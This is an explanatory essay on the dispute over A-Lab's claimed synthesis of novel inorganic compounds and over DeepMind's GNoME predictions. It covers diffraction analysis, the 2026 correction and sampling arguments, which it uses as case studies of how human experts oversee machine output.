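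A-Lab's researchers identified their successful products by powder diffraction, counted a target as made when it was the main part of a mixture, and called the targets novel based on an automated search that they described as incomplete. Solid-state chemists usually ask for more evidence. According to Leeman and colleagues, they try to make a nearly pure sample of a new material, because measuring the elements in a mixture gives only an average over everything in it. The American Chemical Society, the German Chemical Society and Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry require both a structure and a measured composition for newly reported materials. A-Lab's team could measure composition, since the article's supplementary information describes one such measurement, which the researchers used to find out why a synthesis had failed.

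The article's Methods section disclosed the 50% threshold, the limits of the novelty search and the use of disordered models. The supplementary files contained the diffraction plots and the structures fitted to them. Referees normally receive such files with the manuscript. If these referees did, they had nearly everything the critics later used, apart from the earlier literature on each compound.

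### What the crystallographers found

Palgrave began posting objections on X soon after the article appeared on 29 November 2023. He also wrote to Nature and told VentureBeat (*AI meets materials science*) that some of the models were "completely different to the data". Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton University, then offered to work with him on a fuller analysis. With five colleagues, they went through all 43 claimed products and submitted their critique at the end of January.

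The crystallographers found four kinds of error. For each kind, the table shows how many products it affected, out of the 36 that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes, and what a referee would have needed to notice it.

| Error | Products affected, of 36 | What a referee would have needed |
|---|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 | Some experience of reading diffraction plots |
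| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 | Time to compare each structure file with its database entry |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and a disordered form is already known | 24 | Knowledge of related compounds and of how ordering would change the pattern |
| The compound is correct but someone had already reported it | 3 | A literature search |

The counts add up to more than 36 because many products had several errors. Half of the 36 products had a very poor fit. Another 16 had an acceptable fit that gave no evidence of the predicted order. One more had an acceptable fit but was a known compound. The last was the calcium iron phosphate that A-Lab made on its sixth attempt, and other chemists had recently reported that one too.

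The remaining seven of the 43 were partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the powder. They matter for the headline figure. The 36 full successes included the two that people had finished by hand, so A-Lab had achieved 34 on its own, and the claim of 41 depends on adding the seven partial ones. (The January 2026 correction also arrives at 36 successes, but for a different set of compounds.)

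Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, a success rate of 5%. The fits for two of the three were so poor that the critics found it hard to say whether the compounds were present, but they gave A-Lab the benefit of the doubt because both compounds were known to exist. People had finished one of these two by hand, so by this count A-Lab made two targets on its own.

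Other chemists had reported all three compounds between 2021 and 2023. The compounds could therefore count as new to the prediction system, which used data from 2021, but none was new in the plain sense. The last row of the table has a slightly different set of three. It leaves out the calcium iron phosphate, which had no errors in its analysis, and includes a magnesium titanium phosphate that chemists had reported in 1993.

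The critics had neither the samples nor the original data files, so they traced the published plots with digitising software. They then refined the traced data without knowing the exact settings of the diffractometer. They acknowledge that the tracing lost quality and that their own fits could be improved. They published new refinements for only some of the products, and for most of the others they named known compounds that might explain the pattern. These limits hardly affect the complaint about poor fits, which anyone can check against the original plots. They matter more where the critics propose a particular mixture of known compounds, because better data might favour a different one.

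For the largest group of errors, the critics' claim is that nothing shows the atoms to be ordered, which is weaker than saying that they are disordered. For some of these products the critics had direct evidence of disorder, because a strong peak that ordering would produce was missing. For others, the ordered and disordered arrangements give almost the same pattern, and in one case the peak that would distinguish them lies at 9.3°, just below the range that A-Lab scanned. Requiring proof of order is a sound rule for deciding what to publish, but it doesn't settle whether the atoms in these other products were ordered.

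### Whether A-Lab was a sandwich

A sandwiching experiment needs a machine that is worse than the experts, and A-Lab's analysis clearly was. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the refinement was "very beginner, completely novice human level". Ceder, the project's co-leader, had already written on LinkedIn in December 2023 that he had "no doubt" a human could refine the samples better, and that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. He and the critics disagreed about most things, so their agreement on this point is good evidence.

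The machine also has to be better than its supervisors, which is harder to judge here because there were several of them. The closest were the authors, who were experts. Nathan Szymanski, the lead author, had helped develop the network that named the compounds and wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, *Automating the Synthesis and Characterization of Inorganic Materials* (2024), under Ceder. The authors knew that metals can share positions, since they had refined some products with disordered models. They could also refine patterns by hand, as they later did for every success they still claimed. A program trained on eight patterns of one compound was not better at this than they were, so the authors and their machine did not meet this condition for sandwiching.

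A referee who refined patterns for a living would also have been better at it than the machine. But the article combined robotics, machine learning, DFT and crystallography, and editors usually choose referees to cover different parts of such a paper. A machine-learning specialist who had never refined a pattern would have been less skilled than even a novice program, so for that referee the arrangement was sandwiching. If there was one referee of each kind, the machine-learning specialist may have relied on the crystallographer, who may have had time to look at only a few plots. We don't know who the referees were, so we cannot say which of these happened.

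Speed was the machine's one clear advantage over people. It ran about 21 experiments a day, while seven chemists needed two months to publish their assessment of 43 products, though they were surely doing other work as well. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if people still have to analyse every sample. Sandwiching experiments address a similar problem, since supervisors who could check any one result but don't have time to check them all must also trust the machine for most of them.

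Lack of time could well explain why the referees missed the errors about order. To check for them, a referee has to look up the related compounds, work out how ordering would change the pattern and compare the result with the plot, and repeat this dozens of times. But lack of time is a poor explanation for missing the 18 bad fits, because an experienced analyst needs only a few minutes to see that a model misses the tallest peaks, and Palgrave saw the problem soon after publication. Either no referee with that experience looked at the plots, or one did and decided they were good enough for a demonstration of robotics.

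The machine also seems to have lacked the necessary skill rather than used it unreliably. Its developers had trained the refinement program only to reduce a misfit, and there is no sign that a better supervisor could have drawn more skill out of it. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University who was not among the critics, told Chemistry World that such systems need training to handle atoms that share positions. Until they have it, she said, a knowledgeable human must determine what was made.

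### What the gap measures

The referees let through a claim of 41 new compounds, and the experts recognised three at most. This difference doesn't show that oversight failed almost completely, because the referees judged the article as a whole rather than each compound. The article was mostly about robots, recipes and planning software, and a referee can recommend such an article without vouching for every product in it. Latturner accepted the criticism of the diffraction analysis and still thought the approach was "worthy of high-level publication".

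The researchers also made some of the errors themselves. They wrote the rules that selected targets whose disordered forms were already known, and they chose the word "novel". In the cases that the article's Methods section describes, they replaced an ordered model with a disordered one and counted the result as a success. The poor fits started with the software, but the researchers were supposed to take over when that happened.

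The dispute over the 16 products with an acceptable fit and no evidence of order is partly about standards. The authors counted a disordered product as a success and the critics did not, so the two sides could agree on a product's structure and still score it differently. A referee who approved these products may have shared the authors' standard. In that case it would be unfair to say the referee missed an error, except where the article used one of these products to support a claim of novelty.

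That leaves the 18 poor fits as the clearest failure of review. The authors have since refined the patterns again and stand by most of their results, so some of these compounds may have been in the powder all along. But the referees had to judge the evidence they were given, and a model that misses strong peaks is not good evidence for what a powder contains. Sandwiching trials usually score only whether the final answer is right, so a referee who approved a correct answer based on a bad plot would pass, even though the same habit would also let false answers through.

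All this expertise existed in 2023. The authors could have refined 43 patterns by hand before submitting the article, and an editor could have asked a crystallographer to look only at the plots. The gap therefore mostly measures how little of that expertise anyone used. It is much weaker evidence about the situation scalable oversight is meant for, in which nobody can do the work better than the machine.

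A-Lab's data now get the expert check that was missing. *The Precursor Genome*, a later dataset of 1,035 reactions that the laboratory ran autonomously, contains 1,950 automated refinements made with newer software. Human experts graded each refinement on a three-level scale, so there is a score for each result rather than one verdict on a whole paper. This check still depends on having enough people who read diffraction patterns better than the software does.

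## A-Lab as a debate: the arguments, the replies and the 2026 correction

The argument over A-Lab lasted a little over two years. It started on X and LinkedIn, continued in a physics journal and the news, and ended back in Nature. The two sides disagreed about which compounds could have produced a diffraction pattern and about who had to prove what, but rarely about what the pattern looked like.

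### The exchange, turn by turn

Palgrave began with posts on X in which, according to VentureBeat, he argued that A-Lab's software had misidentified several products and that chemists already knew some of the others. In his letter to Nature, he wrote that "serious doubts exist over the central claim of this paper".

Ceder replied on LinkedIn in December. He conceded that a human could do better, but added new data that he said confirmed the syntheses. According to VentureBeat, the data supported the claim that the products had the right ingredients. That answers only part of the objection, because a powder with the right elements in the right proportions may contain the predicted compound, a disordered version of it, or several already known compounds with the same overall composition.

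Palgrave and Schoop replied on social media and then posted the full critique as a preprint in early 2024. PRX Energy published it on 7 March. They still objected to the bad fits, but by then they also argued that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

Leeman and colleagues also responded to two defences from Ceder's group. The first was that A-Lab quickly proves that a substance can be made, so that human chemists can take over and study it. The critics replied that the data did not prove this, because in at least 40 of 43 cases one could read them as evidence of a failed synthesis. The second defence was that the materials were "new to the A-Lab". The critics wrote that even if that was true, the title and abstract were "highly misleading" in referring to "novel materials".

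Ceder's laboratory did not reply to Chemistry World in time for its article on the preprint. In 2025 Ceder told Nature that researchers had re-analysed the data in detail and found A-Lab's identifications reliable. He added that making a disordered version of a predicted ordered compound is "typically characterized as a success". The team set out its re-analysis in an Author Correction, which Nature published on 19 January 2026.

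Few readers can have followed all of this, whereas in a debate experiment a single judge would have heard every turn. The posts on X were about bad fits and the correction was largely about the word "novel", so someone who read only one of them saw only part of the argument.

The two sides also had unequal access to the evidence, whereas two copies of one AI system would have started with the same data. A-Lab's team had the original measurements, and the critics had only their tracings of the published plots. The critics' software could not pick out the green dots that marked the measured intensities, so they traced the calculated line and the difference curve underneath it, then added the two to reconstruct the intensities.

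Three of the disputed compounds show how much a reader without training in diffraction could have settled.

### Mg3NiO4: a peak that anyone can look for

Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide both have the rock-salt structure, and they dissolve in each other in any proportion. The Materials Project lists an ordered compound, Mg3NiO4, with nickel at the corners of each cubic cell and magnesium at the centres of its faces. A-Lab failed to make it, but the researchers reported a pure sample after regrinding and reheating the powder by hand.

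Bragg's law gives the angle at which to look for the order. The cell is 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and X-rays from a copper source have a wavelength of 1.541 ångströms. For reflections from opposite faces of the cell, sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, so θ is 10.6°. The detector sits at twice that angle, so the peak is at 21.1°.

The layer of atoms halfway between the two faces determines whether the peak appears, because its reflection is exactly out of step with theirs. If the metals mix at random, all the layers scatter equally on average and the reflections cancel. In the ordered compound, layers with equal numbers of nickel and magnesium ions alternate with layers whose only metal is magnesium. A nickel ion has 26 electrons and a magnesium ion has 10, so the cancellation is incomplete and a peak remains.

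Leeman and colleagues point out that the measured pattern has no peak at 21.1°, which a reader can check by finding that angle on the horizontal axis. The structure file that A-Lab's team used for its fit also has the two metals sharing their positions at random, so the team's own model contains no order either.

The critics even confirmed that the composition was right. Pure magnesium oxide has a cell 4.214 ångströms wide, and pure nickel oxide's is 4.172 ångströms wide. By Vegard's law, a width of 4.203 ångströms corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in Mg3NiO4.

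The energies also favor a random mixture over the ordered compound. Szymanski and colleagues calculated that the ordered compound was only 11 meV per atom more stable than the powders it had to form from. Their calculation did not include the effect of random mixing, which at the experiment's temperature of 1,000 °C and a three-to-one ratio lowers the free energy by about 31 meV per atom. Leeman and colleagues do not rule out the ordered compound, but expect making it would take a different method.

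The dispute narrowed to a single fact that a layperson can check, as the inventors of debate had hoped. But neither side had to concede, because A-Lab's team counts the version with randomly arranged metals as a success. Its rule covers "partially disordered" products, which is a loose description of a crystal whose metals show no order at all. The team no longer presents the material as new to science, and its corrected supplement cites a 1992 paper in which Feng and Seehra reported the same composition.

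### K2TiCr(PO4)3: peaks that belong to something else

A-Lab's fit for this phosphate missed several peaks. Leeman and colleagues showed that all of them belong to chromium oxide (Cr2O3), a common impurity when chemists heat oxides that contain chromium. They then fitted the pattern with Cr2O3 and a known chromium-free phosphate, K2Ti2(PO4)3.

A non-expert can follow the first part of this argument. The pattern has easily visible peaks that the model does not account for, and Cr2O3 has peaks at the same angles. Some of the chromium had therefore not gone into the phosphate, and A-Lab's analysis had left out one component of the powder.

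It is much harder to tell whether the rest of the chromium went into the phosphate. Titanium and chromium ions have between 18 and 21 electrons in these compounds, so replacing one with the other hardly changes the heights of the peaks. The charges in the critics' alternative, K2Ti2(PO4)3, balance only if half of the titanium ions have a charge of 3+, but titanium heated in air, as it was in A-Lab, normally ends up as 4+. Chromium heated in air is often 3+, as in Cr2O3, so a phosphate containing some chromium is quite plausible.

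Such a phosphate would still not be new. The team's supplement lists a 2002 paper in which Norberg described K2TiCr(PO4)3 from single-crystal measurements, with titanium and chromium sharing positions.

The missed peaks are thus good evidence that the fit was careless but weak evidence that the compound was absent. Such peaks are also consistent with the corrected article, in which Szymanski and colleagues say that many samples contain prominent by-products, probably because the reactions were incomplete, and claim only that the target is present too.

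### Sn2Sb2Pb4O13: two structures with almost the same pattern

In the predicted structure of this oxide, tin and antimony occupy separate positions. In 1986 Cascales and colleagues reported a compound with the same composition in which tin and antimony share positions at random. The two ions have equal numbers of electrons, so ordering them adds only very weak peaks. The calculated diffraction patterns of the two structures are therefore almost identical, and a reader can't tell them apart by eye.

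Leeman and colleagues fitted A-Lab's data well with the 1986 compound and some tin oxide. The known compound can therefore explain the pattern, but this does not rule out the ordered compound, which would fit about equally well. More careful analysis of the same X-ray data would probably not have settled the matter.

The argument therefore turned to the burden of proof. The critics hold that a new material must explain the evidence better than known ones do. They base this rule on Occam's razor and on the danger of testing a hypothesis only by looking for confirmation. With so many compounds already on record, a researcher who tests only the hoped-for structure will often find that it fits the evidence.

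The rule will sometimes be wrong. Leeman and colleagues themselves mention a study of mixed-metal phosphates in which neutron diffraction showed that nickel slightly prefers the smaller of two positions. X-rays would have had trouble detecting this because the metals have similar numbers of electrons. But for the lead oxides, earlier evidence points towards disorder. A-Lab claimed five compounds of this family, and Cascales and colleagues had reported disordered versions of all five in 1985 and 1986.

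A-Lab's team could defend the synthesis or the novelty of this compound, but not both at once. The team can avoid having to prove that the compound is ordered by saying it claimed only to have made the predicted composition with the predicted basic structure. But then the disordered compound counts as the target, and chemists have known it since 1986. The ordered compound may be new, but nobody has shown that A-Lab made it.

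The critics ended this part of their case by joking that A-Lab was the latest to rediscover Naples yellow, a pigment related to these oxides. The ancient Egyptians used tin-bearing variants of it, and craftsmen lost and rediscovered it several times over the centuries. This history shows that this kind of compound is old, but not how the atoms in A-Lab's sample were arranged.

### The authors' defence

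The team's view of disorder follows from its aim of testing a database that lists only ordered structures. In that view, if a product matches an entry in composition and basic structure, the database was right that these elements combine in this way.

Leeman and colleagues answer that ordered and disordered compounds differ too much to count as the same material. In spinel oxides, for example, the degree of disorder determines the material's conductivity and magnetic behavior. An engineer who chose a compound for the properties calculated from its ordered structure could end up with a material that lacks them.

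On novelty, the team replies that A-Lab had no recipe for any of its targets and had to work one out. Programs trained on published syntheses of other compounds supplied the successful recipe for 30 of the 36 targets that the team still counts as successes. In a later round of experiments, A-Lab used the results of its failed attempts to find better recipes for nine targets, six of which had given no yield at first. These results would be worth publishing even if chemists had already made every compound. The critics did not attack this part of the work, and they called many aspects of it impressive.

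The claim that the team had meant "new to the prediction platform" all along is less convincing. In the original article, they estimated that 52 of the 58 targets were unreported, which they would have had no reason to do if they had been talking only about A-Lab's training data.

The team answered the criticism about identification with a re-analysis, which was essentially the test that the critics had said was missing. The researchers refined the original measurements by hand. They checked whether any known compound other than the target could explain the peaks and, where one could, compared the two fits. They also searched two databases for impurities that the software had missed, and used the size of the unit cell to estimate the composition of suspected solid solutions.

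Szymanski and colleagues report that, for every success they still claim, only models that included the target fit the data satisfactorily. For a compound such as Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, this can be true only if the known disordered form counts as the target, because that form would fit just as well if it were counted as a rival. The re-analysis therefore answers the objection about poor fits much better than the objection about order.

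### The correction

In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues removed "novel" from the title and acknowledged that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty. They also changed the results.

| | Original article (2023) | Corrected article (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by A-Lab on its own | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | none | 4 |
| Made after further work by hand | 2 | 2 |
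| Experiments | 355 | 353 |
| Experiments that produced their target | 37% | 30% |

One compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, was dropped because the team had mistakenly left it in A-Lab's training data, so it was not new even to the platform. The critics had raised a different objection, that chemists had described a disordered version in 1970. Removing it left 40 reported successes. The re-analysis confirmed 36 and found the other four inconclusive, because known compounds could also explain their patterns.

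The corrected 36 are all targets that A-Lab made by itself, and the original article had called at least three of them partial successes. The critics examined a different 36, which included Mg3NiO4 and another product that people had finished by hand.

Reviewers assessed the re-analysed data before Nature published the correction, so the correction is stronger evidence than Ceder's statements in 2023 and 2025, which readers had to take on trust. The analysis is still not independent, because the authors did the refinements themselves. But these reviewers had an advantage over the original referees, because the critics had already published their objections compound by compound.

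The corrected supplement, which includes a table of earlier publications on each target, may be the most damaging document for the original claim. Excluding Zn2Cr3FeO8, A-Lab or its operators had reported making 42 targets, and the table lists an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition for 38 of them. A few of these reports were very recent, and one came out after the team had submitted its article, but many date from the 1980s and 1990s.

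By contrast, the table lists related reports for only six of the 15 targets that nobody managed to make. A-Lab thus succeeded mostly with targets similar to compounds chemists had already made, and failed more often with the others. This is only suggestive, because the numbers are small and "closely related" is a loose term. One would expect this pattern if known compounds are easier to make, or if an analysis is more likely to find a match when the powder contains a similar known compound.

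That leaves four reported products without a related precedent: CaNi(PO3)4, KBaGdWO6, KBaPrWO6 and Mn7(P2O7)4. The critics doubted all of them. They called the published fits for the two tungsten compounds meaningless and thought the fit for the manganese phosphate was too poor to support any conclusion. The calcium nickel phosphate would have almost the same pattern as the known Ni2(PO3)4, so the data could not show whether it contained any calcium.

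The old claim that A-Lab "discovered and synthesized 41 novel compounds" still appears in PubMed Central's copy of the corrected article, in the original one-sentence summary under the new abstract.

### What each side won

The critics won the argument about novelty in the ordinary sense. The authors withdrew the claim, and their own table supports the critics on most of the compounds. The critics also won on method, because the team has now compared its targets with known alternatives and concedes that its software may not identify mixtures conclusively.

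The authors gave up five of A-Lab's 41 reported successes but kept most of their claims about synthesis. The critics had accepted only three of the 43 products as correctly made. They published their case before the new refinements, so it does not address them.

Much of the difference between the two counts comes from how each side treated disorder. If the 16 products with an acceptable fit but no evidence of order counted as successes, along with the magnesium titanium phosphate from 1993, the critics' total would rise from three to as many as 20. The true figure by that standard is probably lower, because the critics also doubted the composition of some of these products.

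The rest of the gap comes mainly from products the critics thought were badly fitted, where the two sides do disagree about what was in the powder. For example, A-Lab's team had counted Ba2ZrSnO6 as a full success, with the target making up more than half of the powder. Leeman and colleagues instead fitted the pattern with 44% of a known barium tin oxide, only 21% of a known oxide that contains barium, zirconium and tin in the target's proportions, and leftover starting materials.

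According to the critics' analysis, the sample contains a disordered version of the target, but not as its main component. The corrected claim, that the target is present, could still be true, but a chemist who wanted to use the material would also want to know which percentage was right.

### Dara

Ceder's group has since built software that automatically looks for every combination of known compounds that could explain a pattern. Fei, McDermott and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Dara*, and say that several compounds can often fit one pattern, "leading to potential misinterpretation when alternative solutions are overlooked". The critics had made the same complaint about A-Lab.

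Dara starts with the recorded crystal structures that contain only elements present in the sample. It removes duplicates and structures with a calculated energy more than 100 meV per atom above the convex hull. It then builds combinations of up to five of the remaining structures, adding one at a time and running a Rietveld refinement on each combination. It stops adding structures when another would improve the fit by less than 2%. The user gets a list of all combinations that fit about equally well, and can include a predicted structure to see whether known compounds explain the data just as well.

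Refinements are slow, so Dara first gives each structure a quick score:

(matched + wrong height − 0.1 × missing − 0.5 × extra) / total measured intensity

Each term adds up the intensities of one type of peak. Matched peaks appear at nearly the same angle and with similar heights in the measured and calculated patterns. Wrong-height peaks also appear at nearly the same angle in both patterns, but their heights differ by more than a factor of five. Missing peaks appear only in the measured pattern, and extra peaks appear only in the calculated one.

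A missing peak, one that is measured but not predicted by the model, carries a small penalty because another compound in the powder may account for it. An extra peak, one that is predicted but not measured, carries a penalty five times as large because adding compounds cannot remove it. Fei and colleagues note that extra peaks usually mean that the real structure differs from the model, for instance in how its atoms are ordered. The 21.1° peak of Mg3NiO4, which is predicted but absent from the data, is an example.

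Fei and colleagues first tested Dara on 20 mixtures of commercial powders whose contents they knew. With eight-minute scans, the length that A-Lab uses, Dara identified all 20 mixtures correctly, and Jade, a widely used commercial program, identified 18. They then compared both programs with a human expert on 20 reaction products from A-Lab. The expert accounted for every peak in 16 of the patterns, Dara in 15 and Jade in seven.

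The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because the expert had Dara's suggestions to work from, so the two results were not independent. The dispute over A-Lab had also shown that accounting for every peak does not prove that the answer is right.

Another sample shows why it is more honest to report several answers than one. It contained lithium, sodium, aluminium, silicon, cobalt and oxygen, and Dara found four explanations with misfits between 2.20% and 2.33%. All four had the same two main components. The minor component could be silicon dioxide, a cobalt oxide or silicate, a cobalt aluminium oxide or a sodium cobalt oxide, since each has a strong peak near 36.5°. A program that reported only the explanation with the smallest misfit would have chosen one based on a negligible difference.

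A-Lab now uses Dara, which had processed 2,453 patterns from Ceder's group and its collaborators by July 2025. Dara still depends on its databases, and it fails on a well-studied family of disordered lithium manganese titanium oxides because the ICSD has no entry for them. It may also suggest chemically implausible phases, such as metallic sodium in a powder that has been sitting in air, where sodium would quickly react.

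Dara does not determine which atoms share positions; Fei and colleagues leave that to experts. When a predicted compound and a known one fit equally well, they recommend further tests, such as using an electron microscope to measure which elements are present. That could show whether the phosphate in the K2TiCr(PO4)3 sample contains chromium, but not whether tin and antimony are ordered in Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions.

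## GNoME and the carbon-capture candidates: arguing about lists too long to check

A-Lab's critics could check all 43 reported products one at a time. DeepMind's GNoME announcement covered 2.2 million predicted structures, and its public list of the stable ones had 384,870 entries in early 2024. A chemist who spent ten minutes on each entry would need about 32 years of full-time work to finish the list.

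A critic also can't defeat such a claim by finding one bad entry. DeepMind said it had expanded the number of known stable materials about tenfold, which could be nearly true even if tens of thousands of entries were wrong. The critic has to show what share of the list is wrong, and the judge has to decide whether an argument about a few entries applies to the rest.

### How Cheetham and Seshadri examined the list

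Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, proposed in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery* (2024) that a new material should pass three tests. It should be novel, meaning more than a trivial extension of a known compound. It should be credible, meaning that someone could make it with the predicted composition and structure. And there should be some evidence that it is useful. They found "scant evidence" of compounds that passed all three.

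They began by reading the first 250 entries in GNoME Explorer, a collection of 2,047 of the predictions on the Materials Project website. Some looked impossible, such as TbSmF30, which has 30 fluorine atoms for two metal atoms, far more than the metals can bond with. Its predicted structure has molecules of fluorine gas trapped inside. Other entries looked too familiar, such as the arsenate K3Nd(AsO4)2, which is nearly identical to a phosphate that chemists described in 1976. Arsenic often replaces phosphorus in crystals.

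Their most frequent complaint was about disorder. Terbium and samarium ions have the same charge and almost the same size, but GNoME's TbSmSeO2 assigns each element its own positions in the crystal. In a real sample the two would almost certainly mix, giving a compound with the structure of La2SeO2, which has been in the literature since 1960.

The formulas can hide how closely a candidate resembles known compounds. Tb16Ho(ErIr4)3 looks exotic, but terbium, holmium and erbium are all rare earths, which are chemically very similar. The formula contains 16 + 1 + 3 = 20 rare-earth atoms and 12 iridium atoms, a ratio of five to three. Chemists have reported compounds with that ratio and a matching structure for nearly every rare earth.

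Cheetham and Seshadri then drew ten entries at random from the full list and found a known structure for every one. One was Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11. Hafnium and zirconium are among the most similar pairs of elements, and niobium is likely to mix with them in such a compound. Counting all three as zirconium gives Zr16Ir8N4, or Zr4Ir2N, which chemists reported in 1967.

They also made two counts across the whole list. In the first, they found 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium or protactinium, and doubted that anyone could use them. These radioactive elements are so scarce that a ton of uranium yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 entries contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium, which brings the total to about 11% of the list.

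The second count concerned symmetry. Crystallographers sort crystals into 230 space groups according to the rotations, reflections and other operations that leave the structure unchanged. The four most common groups on GNoME's list account for about 35% of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry, a point with matching atoms on opposite sides. Only one of the 24 most common groups in the ICSD lacks such a centre, and it accounts for about 1% of structures. Cheetham and Seshadri attribute this difference mainly to DFT, which gives similar elements separate positions and so lowers a crystal's symmetry.

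### What a sample of that kind can prove

The first 250 entries were not a random sample, and Cheetham and Seshadri say they were looking for obvious shortcomings, so these entries cannot show how common the errors are. They may also differ from the rest of the Explorer, which may differ from the full list. But the introduction to their article describes a "small, randomized subset" of both collections, and 404 Media's *Is Google's AI Actually Discovering 'Millions of New Materials?'* reported that they had randomly sampled the 380,000 structures, when only ten entries were chosen that way.

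Ten random entries do support a calculation. Suppose a share p of the list has structures of a genuinely new type. The probability that none of them turns up among ten random entries is

(1 − p)¹⁰

which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%. So the sample is compatible with a list that contains 100,000 structures of new types. Leslie Schoop, one of A-Lab's critics, told 404 Media that chemists know about 50,000 distinct crystalline inorganic compounds, so 100,000 would be a very large exception.

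Cheetham and Seshadri rely on their experience as well as the sample of ten. They expect few new structure types on the list because chemists rarely find one. That expectation is reasonable, but a non-expert has to take it on trust.

A larger sample would have required much less trust. If 300 random entries had all had known structure types, the limit would have fallen from 26% to 1%. The limit does not depend on the length of the list, so a sample of 300 would also be enough for a list of a billion. At an hour per entry, two chemists could grade the sample in about four weeks. Sampling therefore works even when a list is too long to read, provided that someone competent grades the sample and the judge believes the grades.

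Grading is hard because Cheetham and Seshadri matched structure types, not compounds. They did not find an earlier report of Hf4Ir8N4NbZr11 itself. DeepMind told 404 Media that it had deliberately combined known structures with different elements. Depending on whether that counts as discovery, all ten entries could be discoveries or perhaps none, and checking a sample of entries can't settle which definition is right.

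The two chemists were impressed that one of the ten random entries was a new composition for the sigma phase, a complicated alloy structure. They also found the overall compositions credible and expected the list to contain some strikingly novel compounds, although they had not yet found one.

Robert Palgrave, another of A-Lab's critics, chose an example that readers can judge without a sample and with almost no chemistry. He told 404 Media that DeepMind had predicted a compound with the formula H2O11, and that most high-school students could see it didn't look right. This entry suggests that nobody checked the output for obvious nonsense, but a single entry doesn't show how common such errors are.

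### The objection to the word "materials"

Cheetham and Seshadri also argued that DeepMind had reported only a list of proposed compounds, not new materials. In their field, a compound becomes a material when it does something useful, and nobody had shown that for anything on the list. They added that the word "material" also covers polymers, glasses and composites, none of which GNoME predicts. Jonathan Godwin, an engineer who left DeepMind in 2022 to start a materials company, told Nature it was "pretty implausible" to describe 2.2 million things that nobody had synthesised as new materials.

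A reader can follow this argument without knowing any crystallography, but it is mostly about how DeepMind should describe its list and would apply equally if every prediction were correct. Researchers also use the word "material" more loosely than the two chemists do. The Materials Project, for example, is a database made up largely of calculations.

Only someone who knows electrochemistry can judge one part of the objection. The few uses DeepMind's paper mentioned involved crystals that conduct lithium ions, which battery makers might want as solid electrolytes. Cheetham and Seshadri point out that the proposed conductors contain elements such as tellurium or iodine in a form that lets lithium move easily but usually breaks down at the voltages a battery needs.

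### The replies

DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by all the claims in the paper and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. In 2025 a spokesperson told Nature that the number was more than 700 and that GNoME's structures had helped guide the synthesis of several previously unknown caesium compounds.

The 700 synthesized compounds (736 in the paper, or 0.2% of the stable list) are also a sample, and a more selective one than the critics' 250, because they include only successes. Chemists usually don't publish failed attempts to make a compound, so the number of failures is unknown. The syntheses are good evidence that GNoME can predict compounds that exist, but no evidence that the list is new to chemistry, since other people had made these compounds without its help. The caesium compounds are better evidence that the list is useful,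 but there are only a few of them.

Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the paper's lead authors, has since left DeepMind to found Periodic Labs. Cubuk accepted in Nature that many of the ordered structures will probably turn out to be disordered, and said that GNoME's main purpose is to point towards compounds worth investigating. This is a much smaller claim than the paper's, and few critics would dispute it.

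### Margraf's estimate

Johannes Margraf, a computational chemist at the University of Bayreuth, and his colleagues trained a model on experimentally measured crystals to predict which compounds tend to be disordered. According to Nature, the model predicts that 80–84% of GNoME's stable compounds would be disordered in real life. By comparison, about half of the entries in the ICSD have some disorder.

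This estimate covers the entire list, so sampling bias is not a concern. But the judge now has to trust another machine-learning model to doubt GNoME's predictions. That model uses only the chemical formula, so it cannot predict which elements will share positions in the crystal. It was also trained on compounds that chemists have already made, while GNoME's list is full of combinations they have never tried.

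Some laboratory evidence now supports the model. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, tried to make 34 compounds by melting the elements together in an electric arc. Their targets came from the Materials Project and two similar databases rather than from GNoME, but these databases also represent compounds as ordered.

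Margraf's model rated 14 of the targets as more likely disordered than not. Di Gianluca and colleagues report that none of the 14 formed as predicted and that nine gave a disordered version instead. But for three of those nine, their measurements could not distinguish order from disorder. In two of the three, the uncertainty was about how iron and cobalt were arranged, and the peaks that would show this are at most 0.04% as high as the strongest peak.

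The method may also have favoured disorder, because cooling a melt quickly can freeze a random arrangement in place. The researchers reheated some samples at 1,000 °C for a week, but the predicted order still did not appear in two of them.

Of the 20 targets that the model did not predict to be disordered, eight formed an ordered or mostly ordered compound of the right composition, three of which were already known. Nine others separated into different compounds, so a prediction can fail for reasons other than disorder.

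Even if Margraf's estimate is right, it leaves 16–20% of the list, or roughly 61,000 to 76,000 compounds. That is more than the 50,000 that Schoop says chemists already know. Many of the remaining compounds would fail for other reasons, as some did in the arc-melting experiments. But Margraf's estimate is a much better argument against the predicted structures than against the claim that the list contains many new compounds.

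### Duplicates

Vitaliy Kurlin and Daniel Widdowson, who work on the mathematics of crystals at the University of Liverpool, looked for duplicate entries on the list. Comparing the files directly is not enough, because there are infinitely many ways to choose a crystal's unit cell, and two files can describe the same crystal with completely different numbers.

Widdowson and Kurlin (2021), in *Pointwise Distance Distributions for detecting near-duplicates in large materials databases*, avoid the problem by recording only distances between atoms. For each atom in the unit cell, they list the distances to its nearest neighbours, then combine these lists into a table that does not depend on the choice of cell. They measure the difference between two crystals as the smallest average change needed to turn one table into the other.

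In sodium chloride, for example, every atom has six nearest neighbours at 2.82 ångströms, and in potassium chloride the distance is 3.14 ångströms. If the tables include only those six neighbours, the two salts differ by 0.32 ångströms. The researchers call two crystals near-duplicates if they differ by less than 0.01 ångströms.

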